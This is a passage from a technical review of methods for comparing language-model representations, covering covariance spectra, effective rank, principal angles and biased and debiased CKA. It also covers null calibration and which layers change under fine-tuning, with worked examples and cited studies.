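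Arputharaj and colleagues estimated the slope using the eigenvalues from the tenth to the one 90% of the way down the list, and they warn that a different range can give a different slope. The spectra they plotted from real vision encoders were often almost flat for most of their length and then dropped steeply, so a single exponent describes them badly.

Tests on artificial spectra also showed that the measures respond to different parts of the range. The table gives exact power-law spectra with 1,000 dimensions. The condition number is the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest.

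| α | Effective rank, from eigenvalues | Effective rank, from singular values | Stable rank | Condition number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 787 | 959 | 62 | 5.6 |
| 1 | 180 | 787 | 7.5 | 32 |
| 2 | 5.1 | 180 | 1.6 | 1,000 |

Between α = 0 and α = 0.5, stable rank falls by 94 per cent and effective rank by 21 per cent or less, so stable rank is much more sensitive to small departures from a flat spectrum. Between α = 1 and α = 2, stable rank can fall only a little further, while the condition number grows more than thirtyfold. A derived model could look almost unchanged on one measure and drastically changed on another, so plotting the two full spectra is safer than comparing one summary number. The choice of definition matters just as much, since the same spectrum at α = 1 has an effective rank of 180 under one definition and 787 under another.

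None of these numbers reliably indicates quality either. Arputharaj and colleagues found that, across 260 vision models, RankMe correlated at best moderately with classification accuracy and α was mostly uninformative.

### Equal spectra with different contents

Two models can distribute variance across dimensions in the same way and still represent different things. Suppose 16 sentences cover every combination of four properties: language (English or French), topic (law or sport), tone (formal or casual) and tense (past or present). Four models have two-dimensional hidden states. In each, the first coordinate is 3 or −3 depending on one property, and the second is 1 or −1 depending on another.

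| Model | First coordinate (±3) | Second coordinate (±1) | Eigenvalues | CKA with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | language | topic | 9, 1 | 1 |
| B | language | tone | 9, 1 | 0.99 |
| C | tone | tense | 9, 1 | 0 |
| D | topic | language | 9, 1 | 0.22 |

All four have the same spectrum, with an effective rank of 1.38. A and C have nothing in common. A and D hold the same information with the emphasis reversed. A and B share only their leading property, but CKA scores them as nearly identical.

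### Linear CKA in terms of eigenvalues

Rewriting the CKA formula in terms of the eigenvectors of the inner-product tables *XX*ᵀ and *YY*ᵀ gives the values above. Each eigenvector has one entry per input. The entries of *u*ᵢ, the *i*-th eigenvector of *XX*ᵀ, are the inputs' positions along the *i*-th direction of variance, scaled so that *u*ᵢ has length 1. In model A, *u*₁ is positive for every English sentence and negative for every French one.

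The eigenvalues of *XX*ᵀ are those of the covariance matrix multiplied by *n*, apart from extra zeros. That factor cancels in CKA, so λᵢ can stand for the covariance eigenvalues of the first model and μⱼ for those of the second. With *w*ⱼ as the second model's eigenvectors, the tables are, up to that factor,

*XX*ᵀ = Σᵢ λᵢ *u*ᵢ*u*ᵢᵀ and *YY*ᵀ = Σⱼ μⱼ *w*ⱼ*w*ⱼᵀ

In the numerator of CKA, the entry-by-entry products for one pair of terms, *u*ᵢ*u*ᵢᵀ and *w*ⱼ*w*ⱼᵀ, add up to (*u*ᵢ·*w*ⱼ)². The length of each table is the square root of the sum of its squared eigenvalues. Putting these together gives

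CKA = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (*u*ᵢ·*w*ⱼ)² / (√Σᵢ λᵢ² × √Σⱼ μⱼ²)

The term (*u*ᵢ·*w*ⱼ)² is the squared correlation between the inputs' positions along direction *i* in one model and direction *j* in the other. CKA weights each squared correlation by the eigenvalues of both directions and adds the results over all pairs.

With eigenvalues of 9 and 1 in both models, the denominator is √82 × √82 = 82. The numerators are:

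- For A and B, only the leading eigenvectors match, which contributes 9 × 9 = 81. CKA is 81/82, or about 0.99.
- For A and C, no eigenvectors match, so CKA is 0.
- For A and D, each leading eigenvector matches the other model's second one, which contributes 9 × 1 + 1 × 9 = 18. CKA is 18/82, or about 0.22.

If A and another model shared only the second eigenvector, the score would be 1/82. So agreement on the leading direction counts 81 times as much as agreement on the second, although the leading direction has only nine times the variance.

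The formula also shows that the two spectra set an upper limit on CKA, which is reached when the eigenvectors match in order. For *X* and *S* the limit is 0.78, and the pair reaches it because stretching left the eigenvectors unchanged. Two models whose spectra differ by more than a scale factor can't have a CKA of 1. Models with identical spectra can have any score from 0 to 1 if there are enough inputs.

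Directions with small eigenvalues get low weight but can carry information that a model needs to answer correctly. Li and colleagues removed directions from language models' hidden states and measured accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions with four options each. The accuracy of OLMo-2-7B fell from 97.0 per cent to 15.5 per cent, below random guessing, when they kept only the top 10 directions, but was still 96.6 per cent when they removed only those 10. Results for five other models were similar. Two models could therefore match closely on their leading directions and score near 1 on CKA, yet differ in the directions their answers depend on.

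### Principal angles

The eigenvectors of the covariance matrix are directions in the model's hidden-state space, so comparing them across models makes sense only if the models share axes, as a base and its derived model approximately do. Single eigenvectors are unstable when their eigenvalues are close together. In *X*, where both eigenvalues are 0.5, every direction is an eigenvector. Comparing the whole subspace spanned by the leading *k* eigenvectors avoids this problem if the *k*-th eigenvalue is clearly larger than the next.

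Principal angles measure how far apart two such subspaces are. If the columns of *V* and *W* are the leading *k* eigenvectors of the two models, the cosines of the principal angles are the singular values of *V*ᵀ*W*:

cos θᵢ = σᵢ(*V*ᵀ*W*)

The first principal angle between two subspaces is the smallest angle between any direction in one and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on. Two perpendicular planes in three dimensions share a line, so their first angle is 0 degrees, and their second is 90 degrees.

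The angles should also be compared with a chance level, because large subspaces look partly aligned even when they are unrelated. For two random *k*-dimensional subspaces of a *d*-dimensional space, the average squared cosine is *k*/*d*. When *d* is 4,096, this is about 0.024 for *k* = 100 and 0.5 for *k* = 2,048.

Two models can have small principal angles between their main directions but encode different features along those directions. Models A and C both use the first two axes, so all their principal angles are 0, but A stores language and topic there, while C stores tone and tense. A rotated copy of a model with many dimensions can have large principal angles with the original and still have a CKA of 1. Showing that a derived model keeps its base's organisation requires comparing the eigenvalues, the hidden-state directions, and the positions of the inputs along those directions.

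### How training changes the spectrum

Li and colleagues tracked the covariance spectrum during the training of two families of language models, OLMo-2 and Pythia, with sizes from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. At successive checkpoints, they ran 15,000 passages of web text through the model and recorded the final token's hidden state in the last layer.

Prediction error fell steadily, but effective rank changed in three phases. It first dropped quickly, while the learning rate was still rising and the models produced repetitive text. It then grew two- to threefold, and the models' predictions came to resemble the frequencies of short word sequences in the training data. In the third phase, it fell again as variance concentrated in the leading directions. Most of the improvement on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, came in this phase. Across checkpoints, effective rank was negatively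 correlated with SciQ accuracy, with correlations from −0.62 for OLMo-2-1B to −0.89 for Pythia-6.9B. The researchers describe their findings as mainly correlational.

OLMo-2 and Pythia don't share weights, and their developers trained them on different data, so inheritance can't explain why both went through the same phases. Li and colleagues reproduced all three phases in a small linear classifier when some classes were much more common than others and the model had fewer dimensions than classes. When they removed either condition, the final compression disappeared. Language models meet both conditions, because some tokens are far more frequent than others and the vocabulary is much larger than *d*. Similar spectra can therefore come from the training objective and the statistics of text, without a common base.

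The same study then measured a derived model, Tülu 3.1, which the Allen Institute for AI built from Llama-3.1-8B in three stages.

| Stage | Training signal | Effective rank | Decay exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example answers to instructions | Rises | Falls |
| Direct preference optimisation | Pairs of preferred and rejected answers | Rises | Falls |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | The model's own answers, scored by an automatic check | Falls | Rises |

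Each change was steady throughout its stage, and the last accompanied a change in behaviour. After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model solved more problems from a mathematics competition than it had at the start when allowed 16 attempts per problem, but fewer when allowed 256. The researchers interpret this as a narrower range of answers.

The stages push effective rank in opposite directions, so their effects can partly cancel. A model that has been through all three could end near its base's effective rank even after much further training.

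Supervised training doesn't always raise effective rank. *ShiftRAG* (2026) found that effective rank in the late layers was lower in GritLM than in Mistral-7B, the model it was derived from. GritLM both generates text and produces embeddings for document search. These results aren't directly comparable with those of Li and colleagues, because the models were trained for different purposes and *ShiftRAG* measures the spread of different tokens' hidden states, whereas Li and colleagues used only the final token of each passage.

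*Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes the spectra of weight matrices as evidence of a model's lineage. *GRRR* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both leave the singular values of these matrices almost unchanged across 29 checkpoint transitions, even when the resulting models behave differently. According to that study, the training mainly redistributes strength across directions.

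*The Path Not Taken* (2025) adds principal angles, which researchers have also used on translation models. For Qwen models, it finds that reinforcement learning hardly rotated the leading subspaces of the weight matrices, while supervised fine-tuning rotated them much more and visibly shifted the singular values. The two papers' results agree on reinforcement learning but differ on whether supervised fine-tuning preserves the spectrum. Both papers describe weights, however, and the covariance spectrum of hidden states also depends on the inputs and on every earlier layer, so a stable weight spectrum doesn't guarantee a stable hidden-state spectrum.

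### Similar spectra in models with no common base

If equal spectra were strong evidence of shared structure, they should at least help to match one model's representations with another's. Sarkar (2026) tested this in *On the Spectral Geometry of Cross-Modal Representations* with two separately trained models, the image encoder DINOv2 and the sentence encoder MiniLM. He used 1,000 photographs with five captions each and averaged the embeddings of each photograph's captions.

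This study used the spectrum of a graph in place of the covariance spectrum. For each encoder, Sarkar linked every item to its 15 nearest neighbours, with larger weights *W* for closer pairs, and computed the normalised graph Laplacian:

*L* = *I* − *D*^(−1/2) *W* *D*^(−1/2)

where *D* is a diagonal matrix that holds the total weight of each item's links. An eigenvector of *L* assigns one number to each item. When the eigenvalue is small, linked items get similar numbers, so the first eigenvectors pick out broad groups and later ones finer distinctions.

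Sarkar took the 50 smallest eigenvalues above the trivial one from each encoder. They ranged from 0.032 to 0.662 for images and from 0.030 to 0.655 for text. After dividing each list by its largest value, he found a root-mean-square difference of 0.043 between the two lists.

He then fitted a functional map, a matrix that translates patterns over the image graph into patterns over the text graph. If the *i*-th eigenvector of one graph corresponded to the *i*-th of the other, most of the matrix's weight would be on the diagonal. The average share on the diagonal was below 0.05, compared with 0.02 for weight spread evenly over 50 columns, so the eigenvectors showed almost no one-to-one correspondence. The map was also far from a rotation. Its orthogonality error, which is 0 for a perfect rotation, was 70.15, while maps between similar three-dimensional shapes typically have errors below 0.1.

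The map also retrieved captions poorly. The table shows how often each method ranked the right caption first, using a given number of known image–caption pairs, called anchors, for fitting. Relative representations describe each item by its similarities to the anchors. Chance accuracy is 0.1 per cent.

| Method | 20 anchors | 100 anchors | 500 anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional map | 0.9% | 2.2% | 4.3% |
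| Relative representations | 3.4% | 13.4% | 26.6% |
| Procrustes rotation | 2.1% | 12.1% | 55.5% |

Sarkar evaluated retrieval over all 1,000 pairs, which appear to include the anchors used to fit the Procrustes rotation. The anchors make up 2, 10 and 50 per cent of the pairs, so they may account for much of the rotation's success. The functional map had the same advantage but still did badly.

Sarkar concludes that the encoders have similar complexity but organise it differently. The evidence for similar complexity is weaker than the evidence for different organisation. He gives no spectral distance for unrelated data, so it is unclear whether 0.043 is unusually small, and maps between similar shapes typically have a distance below 0.01. As Sarkar acknowledges, both graphs also had 15 neighbours per item and weights scaled to the local distances, which could make their spectra alike whatever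 the encoders had learned. The experiment used one graph setting and one random choice of anchors.

Brain recordings give a clearer example of similar spectra with different contents. Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2024), in *Universal Scale-Free Representations in Human Visual Cortex*, measured responses to thousands of photographs. In the visual cortex, variance followed a power law with an exponent of about 1.6 in every participant. A frontal region that isn't specialised for vision had a similarly shaped spectrum, even though its signal was about ten times weaker and much less consistent from person to person.

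*Wiener Representation Filtering for VLM Hallucination Suppression* (2026) reports that hallucination-related variation has a similar spectrum in three vision-language model architectures, with a few large eigenvalues and a long tail. It treats this as evidence of a general property of such models. But many systems have spectra of this shape, so the resemblance is weak evidence of a common mechanism.

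Sampling alone can also make spectra agree. Suppose the data are pure noise with a true variance of 1 in each of 4,096 dimensions. With 15,000 inputs, random matrix theory predicts that the eigenvalues will follow the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, spreading from about 0.23 to 2.32. Two unrelated noise matrices of this size would therefore have almost identical spectra. *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (Ettori, 2026) uses this distribution as a baseline and measures how far the spectra of hidden states depart from it.

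### Comparing spectra rank by rank

Gauthaman and colleagues went beyond the spectrum by measuring how much of the variance at each rank two people shared. For rank *k*, their score is

*r*ₖ = Σₖ(*X*, *Y*) / √(Σₖ(*X*, *X*) Σₖ(*Y*, *Y*))

where Σₖ(*X*, *Y*) is the variance that the two sets of responses share along the *k*-th direction, and the other two terms are the variances within each person. They fitted a Procrustes rotation on some images and computed the score on others, so that unrelated responses would score zero on average. With the rotation, they found shared variance across more than a hundred directions. When they matched the brains by anatomy alone, they found it in only about ten. Conventional RSA also responded to only a handful of directions.

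One could run the same calculation on a base and a derived model, first in the original axes and then after a rotation. High scores in the original axes would indicate that the models use the same directions for the same inputs. The ranks at which scores fell would show where the models start to differ, whereas a single CKA value could hide a difference that began at the twentieth direction.

A summary of the spectrum also loses information within a single model. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) examines how models choose among candidates in a prompt. The rank of the hidden states was enough to find the depth at which the spectrum changed, to within one sampled layer of the full covariance analysis on 96.84 per cent of prompts. But rank scored only 31.3 per cent at locating the relevant candidate, no better than chance, while a map of covariance between tokens scored 83.3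 per cent.

### What a spectral match shows about a multimodal model

For a base language model and its multimodal extension, a difference between spectra is easier to interpret than a match. If the two models process the same text and their spectra differ by more than sampling error, the derived model's representation can't be a rotated copy of the base's. The direction of the change shows whether further training concentrated variance or spread it out, and a layer-by-layer comparison shows where. Like any comparison of a matched pair, this one can't establish that images caused the change.

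Spectra can match for several reasons. The backbone may have barely changed, it may have rotated, or its directions may now encode other information. The effects of successive training stages may also have cancelled out. Even an unrelated language model could have a similar spectrum, so a match is little evidence of inheritance unless the researcher shows that unrelated models of the same size differ more. A match also does not show whether a probe or steering vector made for the base will still work.

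*Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) argues from a linear approximation that a new task needs more examples if it depends on directions in which earlier training has reduced variance. If this holds for multimodal training, a base model with a low effective rank could be harder to extend to images when the new task relies on its low-variance directions.

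A limited search found no study that compares the covariance spectrum of a base language model with that of a multimodal model built on it, using the same text. The nearest work measures effective rank only within finished multimodal models. *Diff-eRank* (2024) measures it at five points in LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-v2: after the vision encoder, after the connector, and at the language model's output for images, text and image–text pairs. It uses the closeness of the three output values as a measure of image–text alignment. Models A and C would score perfectly on such a measure because their effective ranks are equal, although they have no other property in common.

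*Relational Spatial Alignment for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compares the effective rank of image-token states at layer 24 in robot-control models trained with different methods. It finds that forcing depth features directly into the model concentrates variance in fewer directions. It also changes the rank deliberately and links it to success at the robot's tasks. Because the comparison is between training methods, it does not show how far any of the models moved from the language model it was built on.

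## When unrelated representations get high scores

### Small samples and many dimensions

Two models can have a high CKA score even if their representations are unrelated. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, filled two matrices of 200 rows and 8,192 columns with independent Gaussian noise and got a linear CKA of 0.976. They were studying tests of whether one language model descends from another, such as REEF, which relies on CKA scores from 200 prompts.

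The high score comes from the diagonal of the Gram matrix *XX*ᵀ, the table of inner products between rows. Each diagonal entry is the inner product of a row with itself, a sum of *d* squared values that averages *d*. Each off-diagonal entry is the inner product of two independent rows, so it averages 0 and has a variance of *d*. With 8,192 columns, the diagonal entries are about 8,192 and the others are typically about 90 in magnitude. Both models' Gram matrices therefore have their largest entries on the diagonal.

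CKA is the cosine between the two tables, and its expected value for noise follows from three sums:

- In the numerator, the *n* diagonal products add up to about *nd*². The off-diagonal products average 0.
- In the denominator, the squared diagonal entries of each table add up to about *n*(*d*² + 2*d*).
- The squared off-diagonal entries add another *n*(*n* − 1)*d*, for a total of *nd*(*d* + *n* + 1).

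Dividing the first sum by the total gives

CKA ≈ *d* / (*d* + *n* + 1) ≈ 1 / (1 + *n*/*d*)

For 200 inputs and 8,192 dimensions, *n*/*d* is 0.024 and the result is 0.976. This derivation leaves out centring, which makes little difference here. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) gives a more general formula for matrices of different widths.

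The bias shrinks slowly as inputs are added. With 4,096 dimensions, noise scores about 0.96 on 148 inputs, 0.80 on 1,000 and 0.58 on 3,000.

The bias also hides real differences. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that, for a fixed number of inputs, CKA approaches 1 as width grows, even if the two representations are only partly related. If two Gaussian representations share half their variance, their true CKA is 0.25. With 200 inputs and 8,192 dimensions, their expected score is 0.982, barely above the 0.976 for pure noise.

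### Debiased CKA

Debiased CKA leaves out the diagonal. Let *K̃* and *L̃* be the tables *XX*ᵀ and *YY*ᵀ with zeros on their diagonals, and let **1** be a column of *n* ones. The estimator is

*H*(*K*, *L*) = [ tr(*K̃L̃*) + (**1**ᵀ*K̃***1**)(**1**ᵀ*L̃***1**) / ((*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)) − 2(**1**ᵀ*K̃L̃***1**) / (*n* − 2) ] / (*n*(*n* − 3))

debiased CKA = *H*(*K*, *L*) / √(*H*(*K*, *K*) *H*(*L*, *L*))

The term tr(*K̃L̃*) is the sum of the products of matching off-diagonal entries, and the other two terms account for centring. *H* estimates the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), the measure of dependence in CKA's numerator. Song and colleagues derived the estimator, and Kornblith and colleagues added it to CKA in an updated version of their paper. On the same Gaussian noise, Tang and colleagues got a debiased score of 0.001. Debiased scores can be slightly negative by chance.

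Murphy and colleagues tested both versions on real data by comparing two image classifiers with recordings of people's brain activity as they viewed photographs. They then shuffled the brain responses so they no longer matched the photographs. Ordinary CKA fell only slightly for functional MRI and not at all for magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records magnetic fields from brain activity. Debiased CKA was zero for all the shuffled data. Without shuffling, it was slightly positive for MRI and still zero for MEG, so the high ordinary CKA scores for MEG were not evidence that the classifiers matched the brain.

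The effect of width varies between measures. In simulations with independent data, Gröger and colleagues found that the normalised Procrustes score rose with width, as CKA did. Mean CCA peaked when the number of dimensions was close to the number of inputs. RSA stayed near zero, and neighbourhood overlap stayed close to its chance level whatever the width.

### Why hidden states show less inflation

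Gaussian noise has equal variance in every direction, but hidden states don't. If the covariance eigenvalues are λᵢ, a diagonal entry of the Gram matrix averages Σλᵢ and an off-diagonal entry has a variance of Σλᵢ². Repeating the derivation with these values replaces *d* with the participation ratio:

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

CKA of independent data ≈ 1 / (1 + *n*/PR)

This holds when both representations have the same participation ratio. Like effective rank, the participation ratio equals *d* when all directions have equal variance and falls as variance becomes concentrated in fewer directions. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) also uses participation ratios to describe how limited sampling distorts CKA.

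A few large dimensions are enough to keep the participation ratio low. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the largest dimension holds about 9 per cent of the variance on average, ranging from 1 to 17 per cent across models. A share of 9 per cent limits the ratio to 1/0.09², or about 123, however wide the model is. With 200 inputs, independent data with such a spectrum would score at most about 0.38.

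The bias differs between model families. According to *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), in models with very large activations in their middle layers, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B, only one or two directions account for 50 to 90 per cent of the variance in those layers. In models whose activations grow gradually, such as Llama-3-8B, it takes hundreds of directions at every depth to account for that much.

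In Tang and colleagues' experiments on the hidden states of 14 language models, debiasing lowered the average score of unrelated pairs from 0.718 to 0.646. Small-sample bias therefore accounted for only about a tenth of the original score.

A base model and its derived model have the same width, but the participation ratio can differ from layer to layer. Ordinary CKA could therefore dip at a layer with a lower participation ratio, even if training changed that layer no more than its neighbours.

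### Weaknesses that remain after debiasing

CKA is sensitive to a shift in the hidden states for a subset of inputs. Murphy and colleagues cite work by Davari and colleagues, who used such shifts to change CKA scores without changing what a network did. Suppose hidden states have a variance of 1 in each of 100 dimensions, so they lie about 10 units from the centre. In a copy, the hidden states for a tenth of the inputs move 20 units in the same direction. Distances within the moved group and within the rest stay the same, but CKA between the original and the copy drops from 1 to 0.26.

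A score can also rise when both representations shift the same inputs, much as the gap between code and poetry dominated CKA in the earlier example. If two independent representations both move the same tenth of the inputs by 20 units, their CKA rises from 0 to 0.88. Using more inputs wouldn't lower the score, because these are the true values of CKA for such data.

CKA weights directions by their eigenvalues, so a few high-variance directions can determine the result. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that in Llama-2 chat models, the variation in CKA across layers closely follows changes in the top three principal components (the directions with the most variance). This relationship disappears when the analysis includes the top ten.

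A few dimensions can dominate cosine similarity and Euclidean distance. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) reports that one to five "rogue" dimensions drive most of the variation in similarity between tokens, although the models' behaviour doesn't depend on them. It recommends standardising each dimension by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, but this also gives dimensions that are mostly noise the same weight as the rest. A derived model starts with its base's rogue dimensions, so a researcher should compute the score with and without them.

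High-variance noise can also hide real agreement. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) considers two identical representations and adds strong random noise in many dimensions to one of them. If the original representation occupies *k* directions and is measured on *n* inputs, CKA falls to at most about √(*k*/*n*), which is 0.1 for 10 directions and 1,000 inputs. A low score is therefore weak evidence that training erased what the base model had learned.

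Scores also depend on the inputs. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2025) compares 64 vision models on 23 image datasets. The CKA of a given pair varied between datasets, most of all for pairs with mid-range averages and less for pairs with very high or very low ones. Many pairs of base and derived models probably belong to the stable high-scoring group, but the study did not focus on them. A model fine-tuned on medical text might still match its base on news articles but differ from it on medical text, so one dataset is not enough to compare them.

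### Searching over layers

Researchers who compare models with different numbers of layers often score every pair of layers and report the highest value. The maximum of many chance scores is higher than a typical one. Gröger and colleagues show that for *M* layer pairs, the expected maximum under chance is at most

μ + *C*σ√(log *M*)

where μ is the average chance score, σ bounds its random variation and *C* is a constant. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 layer pairs. If the chance scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest would lie a little over three standard deviations above the average. Neighbouring layers have similar scores, which reduces the effect, but deeper models still gain an advantage from the larger search.

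Comparing each layer of a derived model with its counterpart in the base avoids a search for the best-matching pair of layers. Selection still inflates the score if a researcher looks at all the layers and reports only the one with the highest agreement.

### Null calibration

Null calibration compares a score with the scores that the same data give when the inputs no longer match. Gröger and colleagues use the following procedure for one pair of layers:

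1. Compute the similarity score *s* for the correctly matched matrices *X* and *Y*.
2. Shuffle the rows of *Y* at random and compute the score again. Repeat this *K* times; they recommend at least 200.
3. Sort the *K* shuffled scores together with *s*. For a 5 per cent significance level, the threshold τ is the value at position 0.95(*K* + 1), rounded up. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of 201 values.
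4. Compute the *p*-value as (1 + the number of shuffled scores at least as high as *s*)/(*K* + 1).
5. Rescale the score so that τ becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

calibrated score = max(0, (*s* − τ)/(1 − τ))

If the raw score is 0.80 and the threshold is 0.60, the calibrated score is 0.50.

Shuffling the rows leaves the spectrum of *Y* unchanged, so the shuffled scores reflect the same width, participation ratio and outlier dimensions as the real score. In simulations, calibrated CKA scores closely matched debiased ones. Calibration also works for measures that have no debiased version. For linear CKA, 200 shuffles took only 20 milliseconds per layer pair on a GTX 1080 Ti, a 2017 graphics card.

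If a study reports the highest score among many layer pairs, the calibration must include that search. In each round, the researcher applies the same shuffle to every layer of one model, scores all layer pairs and keeps the maximum. The threshold comes from these maxima. Calibrating each layer pair separately and then taking the highest result still inflates the score.

Calibration by shuffling assumes that the inputs are interchangeable when the models are unrelated. Ten questions about the same photograph, or tokens from the same sentence, break this assumption, so the shuffles have to preserve the grouping. Calibration also can't separate broad agreement from a single shared distinction. If two representations are independent except that both shift the same group of inputs, shuffling destroys that match, so the real score is highly significant.

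### Retesting claims of convergence

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models become more capable, their representations grow more alike, even between models trained on images and models trained on text. Gröger and colleagues repeated the original analysis with 1,024 image–text pairs and 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model, again using the highest score over all layers.

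The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with the language model's capability. The Procrustes results come from a subset of 48 pairings.

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes score | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbourhood overlap, *k* = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbourhood overlap, *k* = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

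The trend for neighbourhood overlap hardly changed. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are close to each other, but that there is little evidence of convergence in global structure. The remaining correlation of 0.45 for linear CKA calls for some caution about the second claim. The agreement itself survived calibration, with all 204 pairings still significant on both global and local measures, but the tendency for global agreement to rise with capability largely disappeared.

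Agreement on neighbours didn't extend to exact distances. A version of CKA that counts only very close inputs gave raw scores near 1, but after calibration most pairings scored no higher than chance.

Two later papers dispute where to draw the line between local and global agreement. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also uses 204 pairings and adds a measure based on the shortest network of links that connects all the inputs. All the pairings remained significant on this measure after calibration, and agreement again grew with capability. The paper takes this as evidence that global structure converges, though distances agree less strongly.

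*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that the new measure mostly repeats nearest-neighbour overlap with *k* = 1, so it adds little evidence about global structure. The paper also shows that calibrating a maximum over layers can remove CKA's trend, so global convergence remains an open question. Neighbourhood overlap, however, falls sharply on larger sets of inputs. The paper attributes this at least partly to the fixed *k*, because an input's ten nearest neighbours among 100,000 lie much closer to it than its ten nearest among 1,000.

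The finding that separately trained models have overlapping neighbourhoods has held up best so far. High neighbourhood overlap between a base and its derived model therefore doesn't prove that the similarity was inherited.

### Centered kernel distance

Debiased CKA still has some bias, because it is a ratio of estimates. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that CKA has no unbiased estimator at all. They study centered kernel distance (CKD), a related measure that does have one for its square. CKA is the cosine between the two centred tables of inner products, and CKD is the distance between them:

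CKD² = ⟨*k*, *k*⟩ + ⟨*h*, *h*⟩ − 2⟨*k*, *h*⟩

where *k* and *h* are the centred tables, each divided by its model's number of dimensions, and ⟨*k*, *h*⟩ is the average product of their matching entries. In the four-point example, a direct calculation gives a CKD of 0 between *X* and its rotated copy and 2 between *X* and its stretched copy.

The unbiased estimator leaves out products in which the same input or the same neuron appears twice. The correction for repeated neurons matters in brain recordings because they capture only a sample of the neurons. A researcher who records every dimension of a hidden state needs only the correction for repeated inputs.

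Xiong and colleagues also bound the estimator's variance. For *M* inputs and *N*ₓ and *N*ᵧ sampled neurons, let ε = 1/*M* + 1/*N*ₓ + 1/*N*ᵧ. Then

variance < *C* (CKD² × ε + ε²)

where *C* depends on how extreme the activations are. The rate doesn't depend on the number of dimensions in the input space, so complex inputs such as natural images don't require exponentially more samples. For a fixed budget, the error falls fastest when the numbers of inputs and neurons are about equal. Experiments with random networks, trained image classifiers and recordings from macaque brains agreed with the predicted rate.

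Like Procrustes distance, CKD obeys the triangle inequality, but it changes with overall scale, while CKA does not. Xiong and colleagues recommend estimating the error by resampling the data, but they warn that this is unreliable when CKD is close to zero. CKD may be that low for a lightly fine-tuned model and its base. Xiong and colleagues advise using several measures together and don't claim that CKD is better than the others.

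### Controls for comparing related models

A comparison between a base and a derived model needs four controls, with the same inputs, token positions and layers as the main comparison:

- **A debiased estimator** removes the inflation that comes from having few inputs and many dimensions. For measures without one, null calibration does the same job.
- **Shuffled pairs** show what the measure gives when the inputs no longer match. Debiased CKA should be close to zero. If it isn't, the inputs may be grouped or the analysis may contain an error.
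- **An unrelated trained model** of similar size takes the place of the derived model and shows how much agreement arises without shared weights. Debiased scores between seven unrelated language models ranged from 0.61 to 0.80 in the tests by Tang and colleagues, so a score of 0.75 between a base and its derived model would be weak evidence of inheritance.
- **A randomly initialised model** has the same architecture as the base but no training. Comparing two such models with different random weights shows how much agreement comes from the architecture and the inputs alone, which averaged 0.46 in the same tests.

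## Which layers change under fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on text adds no new kind of input, so the base model can process everything the derived model can. The same is true of most robot-control training, because it starts from a model that already takes images. In both cases, any change in the hidden states comes from a new task or new data.

Early evidence about which layers change came from text encoders. In *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers*, Phang, Liu and Bowman (2021) used CKA to compare the layers inside RoBERTa and ALBERT after fine-tuning on twelve language-understanding tasks. The layers formed an early cluster and a late one, with high similarity within each cluster but not between them. The researchers could also discard the top few layers without hurting performance. These results fitted the view that fine-tuning mainly alters late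 layers, but the CKA comparisons were between layers of the same model, not between each layer and its counterpart before tuning.

### Change by depth in four text models

*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Li, Sen and colleagues, 2026) makes the direct comparison. They fine-tuned all the weights of GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B on one dataset at a time. The six datasets covered sentiment classification, answering questions about a passage, and English–French translation, and most had 9,900 to 36,000 training examples.

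For every model and dataset, CKA showed that representations changed most between the base and fine-tuned models in roughly the last tenth of the layers. In Llama-2-7B, these are the last three or four of 32 layers. The paper doesn't state whether the CKA estimator was debiased, so small-sample bias may have affected the scores.

The same study also used the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to the hidden states of earlier layers to see what the model would predict from them. Fine-tuning improved these predictions mostly in late layers. This test favours late layers, because the output matrix can't decode most early hidden states, whatever they contain. CKA doesn't use the output matrix, so its agreement with the logit lens supports the conclusion that fine-tuning mostly changes late layers.

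CKA can drop in the late layers even if training didn't change their weights the most. Each layer adds its output to the existing hidden state, so a change made at layer 5 is still present at layer 30, along with all the changes made in between. The hidden states could therefore drift further from the base model's with depth even if training altered every layer by the same amount. To isolate one layer's contribution, a researcher could feed the same hidden states into that layer in both the base and the derived model, then compare the outputs.

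### Change and causal importance

The main question in the study by Li and colleagues is whether the layers that change most are also the ones that matter most for the task. They measured importance with edge attribution patching. An edge is a connection from the output of one component, such as an attention head, to the input of a later one. The method runs the model on a normal input *x* and on a corrupted input *x*′, in which mask tokens replace the information that the task requires. In a film review, these are the words that express an opinion. The importance of the edge from *u* to *v* is

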